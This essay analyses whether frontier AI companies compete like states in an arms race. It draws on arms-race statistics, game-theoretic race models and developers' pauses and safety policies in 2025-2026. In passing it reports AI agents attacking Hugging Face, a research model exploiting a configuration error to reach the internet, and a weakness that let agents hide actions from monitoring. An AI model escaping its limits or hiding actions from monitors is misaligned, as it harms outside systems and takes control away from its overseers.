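A commenter objected that Belfield's essay relies on hindsight to judge the scientists. In 1939 nobody could be sure that Germany would fail, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been terrible enough to justify acting on even a modest probability of it. Belfield agrees that the decision to start was defensible. His criticism is therefore strongest for the later years, when better information arrived and neither programme stopped.

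Another commenter pointed out that two stories chosen to illustrate a mistake can't show how common it is. Belfield agreed, saying that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to establish an overall pattern. He also mentions other errors of the same kind. In the mid-1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500. The Soviets made only 93 of the model in question. But governments also underestimate their rivals. The Americans expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets took four years, with the help of secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project.

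These cases weaken the common inference that a rival is racing because a developer says so. When a developer speeds up and says that a rival forced it to, forecasters learn something about what that developer believes, or wants others to believe, but they still need separate evidence about the rival.

### What a forecaster can carry over

The counts of disputes also give a rough idea of how often rivals race, although the researchers collected them for another purpose. An arms race came before 28 per cent of Wallace's disputes, 15 per cent of Diehl's and 21 per cent of those in Sample's test. So even when two states were hostile enough to threaten or use force, they usually had not been racing beforehand. The data leave out rivals who never had a dispute, so these percentages are not shares of all rivalries. Still, they are evidence against assuming that rivalry normally leads to an arms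 race.

*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* is one of the first statistical studies of why arms races begin. Races are expensive for both sides, so states should prefer to settle their disagreement first. The study explains races as a way for rivals to reveal information when they are uncertain about each other, and finds that races are most likely when the stakes are especially important to both.

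This evidence fits the premise that rival states sometimes build up arms in response to one another, especially when the stakes are high and they are unsure of each other. Whether the build-up levels off or keeps growing depends on how strongly they react and how much the cost burdens them. This premise is much weaker than "states race", so forecasts about AI developers based on it should be correspondingly cautious.

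Anyone who attaches a probability to the premise has to say which definition the premise uses. "Four in five arms races lead to war" misdescribes even Wallace's result, since he counted disputes and one long race can contain several. In Sample's figures, about one in four disputes that followed a race became a war. Neither number applies directly to AI companies, which don't settle their disputes by war. But the same factors are worth measuring in both cases: how strongly each developer reacts to the others, how much the cost restrains it, how many rivals it has, and how accurately it knows what they are doing. Some of these factors also appear in models of AI races.

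## Testing whether AI developers are placed like states in an arms race

States in arms races were in similar situations. Each government saw its rival's weapons as a threat to the country, and no higher authority could make both sides stop. Neither could be sure the other would keep to a limit. Each thought an early lead might decide the contest and could direct the national effort from one centre. A government AI project would be in much the same position, so the test matters most for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

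### What a company loses when a rival gets ahead

A state that fell behind in the nuclear race risked attack or coercion, whereas a company that falls behind in AI loses customers and investors and, at worst, closes. If it closes, its staff can find work elsewhere, often at the rival, and its shareholders lose only what they paid for their shares. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* draws a similar contrast with the Manhattan Project. The US government was trying to end a war without invading Japan, which could have caused millions of casualties. The column argues that AI companies face no such emergency and are competing with "the lab next door for the fattest IPO".

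This describes the companies' business but not everything their leaders believe. According to a Romanian news report, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared himself to Szilárd, who pressed for an American bomb because he feared a German one. The comparison does not show that Amodei sees OpenAI as Szilárd saw Nazi Germany. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* recounts that the safety researchers who founded Anthropic had left OpenAI over its approach to safety. People who distrust a competitor that much may be competing for more than market share. We should therefore ask how much worse a company's leaders think the world would be if a particular rival built advanced AI first.

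The comparison with an arms race also depends on whether being first would settle the contest. Kluth quotes Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". Lewis, writing for CEPA, expects the country that is best at creating and adapting to technology to do better economically, but he doesn't expect it to rule the world. In an ordinary software market, a lead lasts until a competitor releases something better. A lead in AI could last much longer if AI speeds up AI research, because the developer with the best model might then improve fastest. People who disagree about whether this will happen may disagree about whether companies will race, even if they agree about everything else.

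### The governments above the companies

The biggest difference between companies and states is that companies have governments above them. American stockbrokers, for example, answer to FINRA, an industry body that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Congress could set up something similar for AI, and an American company could not ignore it the way Italy ignored the League of Nations. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, including tanks, missiles, surveillance and supercomputers.

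But a government that could enforce restraint also has to want it. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

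Government contracts can also work against restraint. Earlier in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. He reportedly suggested it would let him force the company to hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. A government with that much power over a developer could slow it down or speed it up.

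This power stops at the border, so neither the US nor the Chinese government can give orders to developers in the other's country. Anthropic and OpenAI are both subject to the US government and therefore don't compete under anarchy, but an American and a Chinese company largely do. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, China has interpreted recent calls for a slowdown much as the Soviet Union interpreted the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The article adds that nuclear technology was easier to regulate than AI because states developed it themselves. A government can command a company more easily than it can command a foreign state, but it has to learn what the company is doing before it can command it well.

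### Checking whether a rival has slowed down

A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and few people can get either. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to control. The closest is computing power, since one company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. Inspectors could count chips, but a company can use the same chips to serve customers or train a stronger model. A company that promised to do less research would therefore have to let inspectors see how it used its chips as well as how many it had.

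AI companies can try a competitor's product on the day it comes out, whereas the Americans had to guess at Soviet missiles during the Cold War. But a released model doesn't show what its developer is training next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so restraint may become harder to verify when it is most needed.

### Who sets the pace inside a company

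The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this authority with that of Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch.

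Gibbons also says the comparison is limited, because a nuclear launch could kill vast numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when other people use it maliciously. She is warning about concentrated power, so her argument can be sound even if companies don't race. A forecaster instead needs to know whether the head of a company could decide to slow down and enforce that decision.

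OpenAI's history suggests that a chief executive's power is less secure than a president's. In 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sent three other board members secret memos about its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever told one of them he didn't think Altman should "have his finger on the button". The board dismissed Altman that November, but he returned within days after investors and most of the staff objected, so investors and employees can evidently overrule a board.

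Employees have less influence over particular decisions. When some raised concerns about OpenAI's work for the Pentagon, Altman told them they didn't get to "weigh in" on military operations, according to The Decoder. Employees can resign, but the researchers who left to found Anthropic gave OpenAI another competitor. Customers can also both slow and speed up a developer's research. Serving them uses chips that could otherwise do research, but their payments help to buy more chips.

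Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman has said safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. A chief executive who acted on this would need investors to be patient and customers not to leave.

American companies therefore clearly fail one condition, because a government could restrain them all, and they meet the others only in part. This is enough to reject the argument that companies will race because they are in the same position as Cold War states. They might still race because of what each stands to gain or lose.

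### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pause or race, and we score each outcome by how good it is for them. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. A developer that pauses while the other races gets 0.

If racing alone is worth 5, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who would do better if both stayed silent but each have a reason to betray the other.

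Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 3, perhaps because a hasty winner would probably suffer a disaster too. A developer then prefers to pause if its rival will do the same. If p is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so pausing is better when p is above 2/3. This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can abandon the hunt and catch a rabbit alone. Kluth would like the United States and China to play this game, with the benefits of AI as the stag.

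He thinks the present situation may be closer to chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash. The first example becomes chicken if both developers racing is the worst result, worth 0, and a developer that pauses alone gets 2. Pausing is then worth 2 + 2p and racing is worth 5p, so a developer races when p is above 2/3. A developer confident that its rival will pause therefore races in chicken, whereas it would pause in the stag hunt.

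| What a developer gets | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| It pauses alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Its best choice | Race | Pause if the rival probably will | The opposite of what the rival does |

Kluth also notes that rivals who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly can reach stability. Suppose that after each round there is a 50 per cent chance of another, so the developers can expect two rounds. Each pauses until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round. If both keep pausing, each gets 4 per round, for an expected total of 8. A developer that races from the start gets 5 in the first round and an expected total of 2 from later rounds, or 7 altogether, so it does better to keep pausing.

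The result changes if the rival takes an extra round to notice. The cheater then gets 5 in the first round and, on average, 2.5 in the second and 1 in all later rounds combined, for a total of 8.5. Even a short delay in detecting a breach can therefore end a pause that both sides would prefer to keep. A pause can also break down if the first developer to reach some goal wins permanently, because the others can't punish it later.

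These numbers are only illustrations, and people disagree about which game applies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that supporters of a race between countries treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes the payoffs they assume. It argues that they overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so racing isn't in a country's own interest.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose profits would end permanently in a disaster, which becomes more likely as AI capabilities get further ahead of safety. Whether the firms are placed like states in an arms race depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the danger is high, pausing until safety catches up is a stable outcome but racing is not. If the danger is moderate, both are stable, as in the stag hunt, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.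 *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that firms facing a high enough risk would stop if and only if their rivals did. But if they can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the others will stop first.

### A race that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known early model of an AI race, models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, for example, it has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

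A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much of a threat a rival's gain is, which is the condition that companies only partly meet.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. They know only that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, because the winner avoids disaster half the time, so the team gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely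 by 0.01, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

For n teams whose capabilities range from 0 to µ, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. With µ and e equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60 per cent for five. A larger µ also makes the race safer, because the result then depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

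The number of teams is hard to determine. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence. With all 72 counted as teams and µ and e still at 1, the formula would make disaster almost certain, but few of these programmes had a realistic chance of finishing first.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that more information can increase the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capabilities, and 67 per cent whether each team knows only its own capability or also the other's. When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its level of safety equal to its lead, because with any more safety the other team could catch up by dropping all precautions. The average lead is one third, so the average level of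 safety is also one third.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) later qualified this by modelling states that race to use a dangerous military technology. In the model, rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn that they are close. On balance, public information was less risky than private information unless even a small lead was very likely to decide the race. So we can't assume that more openness between AI companies would make them either safer or more reckless.

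### When safer technology makes disaster more likely

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that investment in safety can increase the risk. In its model, two states compete for a strategic advantage. Each starts at one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may move up a level over time. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, use a weaker version that it understands better.

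The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but is more likely to cause a disaster. That danger disappears at the highest level of knowledge, which gives states a reason to wait. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is again enmity, and a disaster gives both −1. Because e is always below 1, each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If each use of the most powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states use it at every stage of the race. If the chance is between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind can hold back until it catches up. Above about 20 per cent, the leader can also hold back, and if the other state catches up, both use only the weaker version.

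If researchers reduce the risk from just above 17 per cent to just below it, each use is slightly safer, but the states use the powerful version more often, so the total risk of disaster goes up. Further reductions lower the total risk again, because the states are already using the most powerful version whenever they can.

The result depends partly on enmity. Greater enmity never reduces the total risk in the model, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help, because bitter rivals will use the dangerous version anyway. If AI companies are less hostile to each other than states are, their race should be less dangerous overall, but a small safety improvement is more likely to backfire. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a small improvement until they can reduce the risk substantially, but they don't conclude that safety research should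 stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* presents a more hopeful model, in which faster progress on safety research makes firms more willing to pause, presumably because they won't have to wait as long. Safety research can therefore slow a race by shortening the wait for safe technology, or speed it up by making it more tempting to use a dangerous version now.

### Gan's model of a commercial race

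Gan studies what would make AI companies race by modelling three that share the risk of a catastrophe and compete for a commercial prize. Each decides how much of its computing power to use for research. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months.

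Gan assumes both the 18 months, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at that speed. Gan then works out how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for the companies to choose that speed. At that speed, waiting another month would reduce the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.083. Impatience and each company's disregard for the harm it does to the others could explain why the companies turn down a month's delay that reduces the hazard by 0.0075, so the prize has to account for the rest of the 0.083.

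The model therefore shows that companies would need a strong commercial motive to race at that speed, as in a patent race, not that they will race. In the model, if one company slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. Each company races harder when there are more of them, and all of them would slow down under a common rule.

### People playing an AI race

In these models, developers work out the best choice and make it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave by having pairs of participants play a game about developing AI. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move forward one step, or unsafe development and move forward one and a half. Unsafe development also had a higher immediate payoff, but it increased the risk of a setback if the player won or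 tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

Different groups faced a maximum setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would lead to safer play, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either.

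Among 338 players, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed.

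In the game, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, as in an earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019). A real AI disaster could also harm rivals and the public. The players also weren't companies with boards, investors and regulators. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that people in a race respond to their rivals' actions, as Richardson's equations assume, even when no state or army is involved.

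### The dispute over the label

Hatz cites scholars, including Matthijs Maas and Katja Grace, who reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole. Maas makes an exception for military uses, as do Paul Scharre and Lamberth. Lewis suspects that people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, criticise those in office or call for measures to reduce a danger.

The critics are right that "arms race" is the wrong term, at least for companies, but the forecast that developers will speed up in response to one another doesn't depend on the term. None of the models above requires the developers to be states, and Stafford and colleagues say that similar dynamics can occur between technology companies.

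Talk of a race may also help to start one. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh as part of a literature warning that the rhetoric of a race could undermine cooperation on responsible AI. As in the missile gap, a country can race against a rival that isn't racing. If believing in a race is enough to start one, the critics could be right that companies aren't in the position of states but wrong to expect them not to race.

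How much a developer's beliefs about its rival matter depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, developers race whatever they expect of each other. In the stag hunt, a developer that would prefer for both to pause will still race if it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to pause, so a false rumour could be enough to make it race. In chicken, a developer convinced that its rival will race has a reason to pause.

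## Comparing the prediction with what developers did in 2025 and 2026

If AI companies behave like states in an arms race, we should see four patterns in their conduct. No company would slow down alone if doing so put it at a real disadvantage. A company would hold back only if it had a secure lead or its rivals held back too. Companies would weaken their safety commitments as rivals caught up, and they would break joint limits unless they could check on one another. This is the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, in which, as Kluth puts it, each company must assume that the other could cheat.

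If AI companies compete like ordinary businesses rather than like states in an arms race, one might slow down alone, usually after something has gone wrong and for about as long as the repair takes. A carmaker, for example, will stop a production line to fix faulty brakes while its competitors keep selling, because crashes would cost it more than the delay. An AI company might also slow down to reassure investors or regulators. On the other two points, the predictions from commercial rivalry and an arms race are much the same. A business has good reason to drop an expensive promise that its competitors never made, and to sign joint pledges that cost it little.

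Restraint counts against the arms-race prediction only if the developer gives something up. A company that delays a model gives rivals time to catch up, but a chief executive can say that the industry should slow down without giving up anything.

### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whether or not other developers did the same. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. According to the news site Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

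Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it won't commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't.

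An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors' position. The strictest promises concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers or have roughly doubled the speed of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will match their level of safety, delaying development if necessary. That promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make the argument. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy just as easily, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay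 development.

These clauses are close to what the arms-race analogy predicts, since they promise restraint only if the company has a lead or its rivals show similar restraint. But Anthropic was anticipating a problem. It says that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it "has not yet arisen". The old promise was also less firm than it appeared, since earlier versions already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by an Anthropic insider who pushed for the change.

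Since April 2026 the policy has also stated that Anthropic may pause in circumstances that the appendix doesn't cover. The policy therefore allows the company to slow down alone but doesn't commit it to doing so.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down three times in two months, each time after a problem with its own systems. Its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in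 October.

The September pause was short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security, blocked internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out. OpenAI announced this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

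Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, a weekly newsletter, that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. OpenAI had therefore withheld one version for about as long as it needed to produce another. This doesn't fit well with a strict arms-race account, in which no company ever accepts a disadvantage alone. It fits very well with the example of the carmaker with faulty brakes, or with an air force that grounds a new bomber after a crash until engineers find the fault. Since states in arms races also repair their weapons, pauses of this kind are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would slow down when its systems were working.

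### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back Mythos, its model for finding flaws in software, from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei's later statement that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, the company made a real sacrifice. But it was ahead, and the arms-race account allows restraint by a developer that is ahead. Mythos could also have helped criminals break into other people's computers, so an ordinary software company might have hesitated to sell it too.

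The second delay is harder to reconcile with a race. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, and he expected them to make up for some but not all of the lost time.

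Anthropic imposed two other limits on itself. It stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from working on more capable successors for its first 14 days, though the model may do safety research during that time.

A six-week delay is long if Amodei is right about how close the companies are. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which collects hostile reactions to his essay, reports his view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks, and a company level with its rival would fall behind. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released two models. No rival is known to have matched the delay.

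Outsiders can't easily confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Better evidence is the document Anthropic filed with the American securities regulator on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month", and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties, so even the sceptical blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

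A company can delay one training run without slowing its overall development. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. Similarly, Germany was building fewer battleships by 1913 while it expanded its army. Judging whether Anthropic has left the race therefore requires looking at how quickly its models improve over a year or more, as well as when a particular run begins.

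### What the companies said to one another

On 12 September, Amodei called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he adopted the language of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of the leading AI companies. The letter showed what some staff wanted, but its signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access but did not commit to slowing down alone. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers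 time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A player in a stag hunt would make this argument, but so might a player in a prisoner's dilemma who hoped to change the rules.

Most replies were friendly but committed the companies to little. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman's agreement that "we need to pace the frontier". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also promised to give evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was also supportive, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg was the exception,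 implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and citing a delay Meta had chosen for itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Altman's promise allows a small test of whether companies keep their word. Anthropic kept its own promise, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools, and may publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised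 in September.

Amodei would count this as a modest success for what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies almost always took more interest in those practices afterwards. If so, commercial rivalry can improve safety as well as erode it, which the arms-race analogy gives no reason to expect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race too. Admitting evaluators is consistent with both accounts, because a company can do it without slowing down.

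Evaluators with access to a company's training plans could still matter later, since they could tell outsiders whether a promised pause took place. In November OpenAI also published data on how its models' perplexity had changed over the years and suggested that the industry use perplexity to measure the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a steep fall would indicate rapid improvement. The measure would work only if companies reported it honestly and used comparable texts.

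### The White House accord

The White House accord of September is one page long. Besides controls and audits, it calls for an internal team to oversee the controls and for board supervision, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories accepted some deadlines on 3 December. They are to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

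The accord is the nearest thing to a joint agreement, but as Gan noted, it sets no limit on speed. A company could meet every one of its deadlines and still race as fast as it could. The prediction that companies will break joint limits that aren't verified remains untested, because they haven't agreed on any such limit. The accord's survival is not evidence against an arms race, nor is its weakness evidence that a stricter accord failed.

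### Other reasons to slow down

Accidents explain OpenAI's pauses well. They explain Anthropic's November delay less directly, because Amodei denied that an incident had caused it. But in September he had written that he wanted a slower pace partly because of the attack on Hugging Face and partly because of AI's growing role in building its successors. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the attack had happened to it, so one company's accident can evidently make another more careful.

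Fear of lawsuits could produce the same caution. Amodei opposes any weakening of liability law and thinks AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This motive is plausible but lacks direct evidence, because no company has said publicly that liability led it to pause.

Many critics thought the real explanation was Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Anthropic had submitted a draft filing before Amodei published his September essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The offering on 19 November raised $81.3 billion. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much the essay contributed.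 The share offering is a good explanation for the timing and tone of the essays but a weaker one for the delay, which Anthropic had listed among the risks to its investors.

A company might also slow down because it expects regulation. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, so it would have less to change than rivals that don't wait. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complains that rules of this kind would let established companies write the law and shut out everyone else. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering making the White House accord legally binding. But a developer that felt trapped in a race would also want a law that stopped its rivals, so lobbying for regulation is poor evidence for either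 account.

### Scoring the prediction

| Prediction | What happened | Fit | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company accepts a real cost to slow down alone | OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model; Anthropic held back Mythos and delayed its next model | Poor | OpenAI was fixing faults; Anthropic may have wanted to reassure investors or prepare for regulation |
| Companies hold back only with a secure lead or matching rivals | Anthropic had a lead when it held back Mythos; in November its lead was at most a few months and no rival is known to have matched its delay | Mixed | Companies delay products that could harm customers or lead to lawsuits |
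| Companies weaken safety commitments as rivals catch up | Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment in February 2026 and cited competition | Good | Any business may drop a costly promise that its competitors never made |
| Joint limits fail without verification | The companies agreed on controls and audits but not on a limit to speed | Untested | Companies readily sign pledges that cost them little |

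The good fit in the third row is weaker evidence for an arms race than it seems. Suppose a company under pressure would be 80 per cent likely to drop an expensive promise, whether the cause was an arms race or ordinary commercial rivalry. Seeing the company drop the promise then gives us no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

Anthropic's November delay is more informative because, if it was real, it refutes a strict version of the arms-race prediction, that no company will accept a loss to slow down alone. It is consistent with a weaker version, that companies will do this rarely and never for long, since one six-week delay is almost no evidence of what companies usually do.

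The record is also smaller than the number of events suggests. Most of it concerns two companies in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's three acts of restraint came in quick succession and in response to similar faults, so they are closer to one observation than to three. Public announcements probably also make the industry look more cautious than it is. Companies like to announce that they have paused for safety, but few would publicise a decision to shorten their tests because a rival was about to release something.

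### Acts that would tell the explanations apart

Anthropic's decision in January 2027 will be an early test. If Google or OpenAI has moved clearly ahead by then and Anthropic still extends the delay because its security work isn't finished, that will be strong evidence against the arms-race account. If Anthropic starts training with that work unfinished and gives its rivals' progress as the reason, the account will look much stronger. METR's staff may be able to say which of these happened.

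If a company paused for a long time with no recent accident and no shares to sell, that would rule out two of the rival explanations. Google would be a useful case because it is already publicly traded and doesn't depend on AI investors the way its smaller competitors do.

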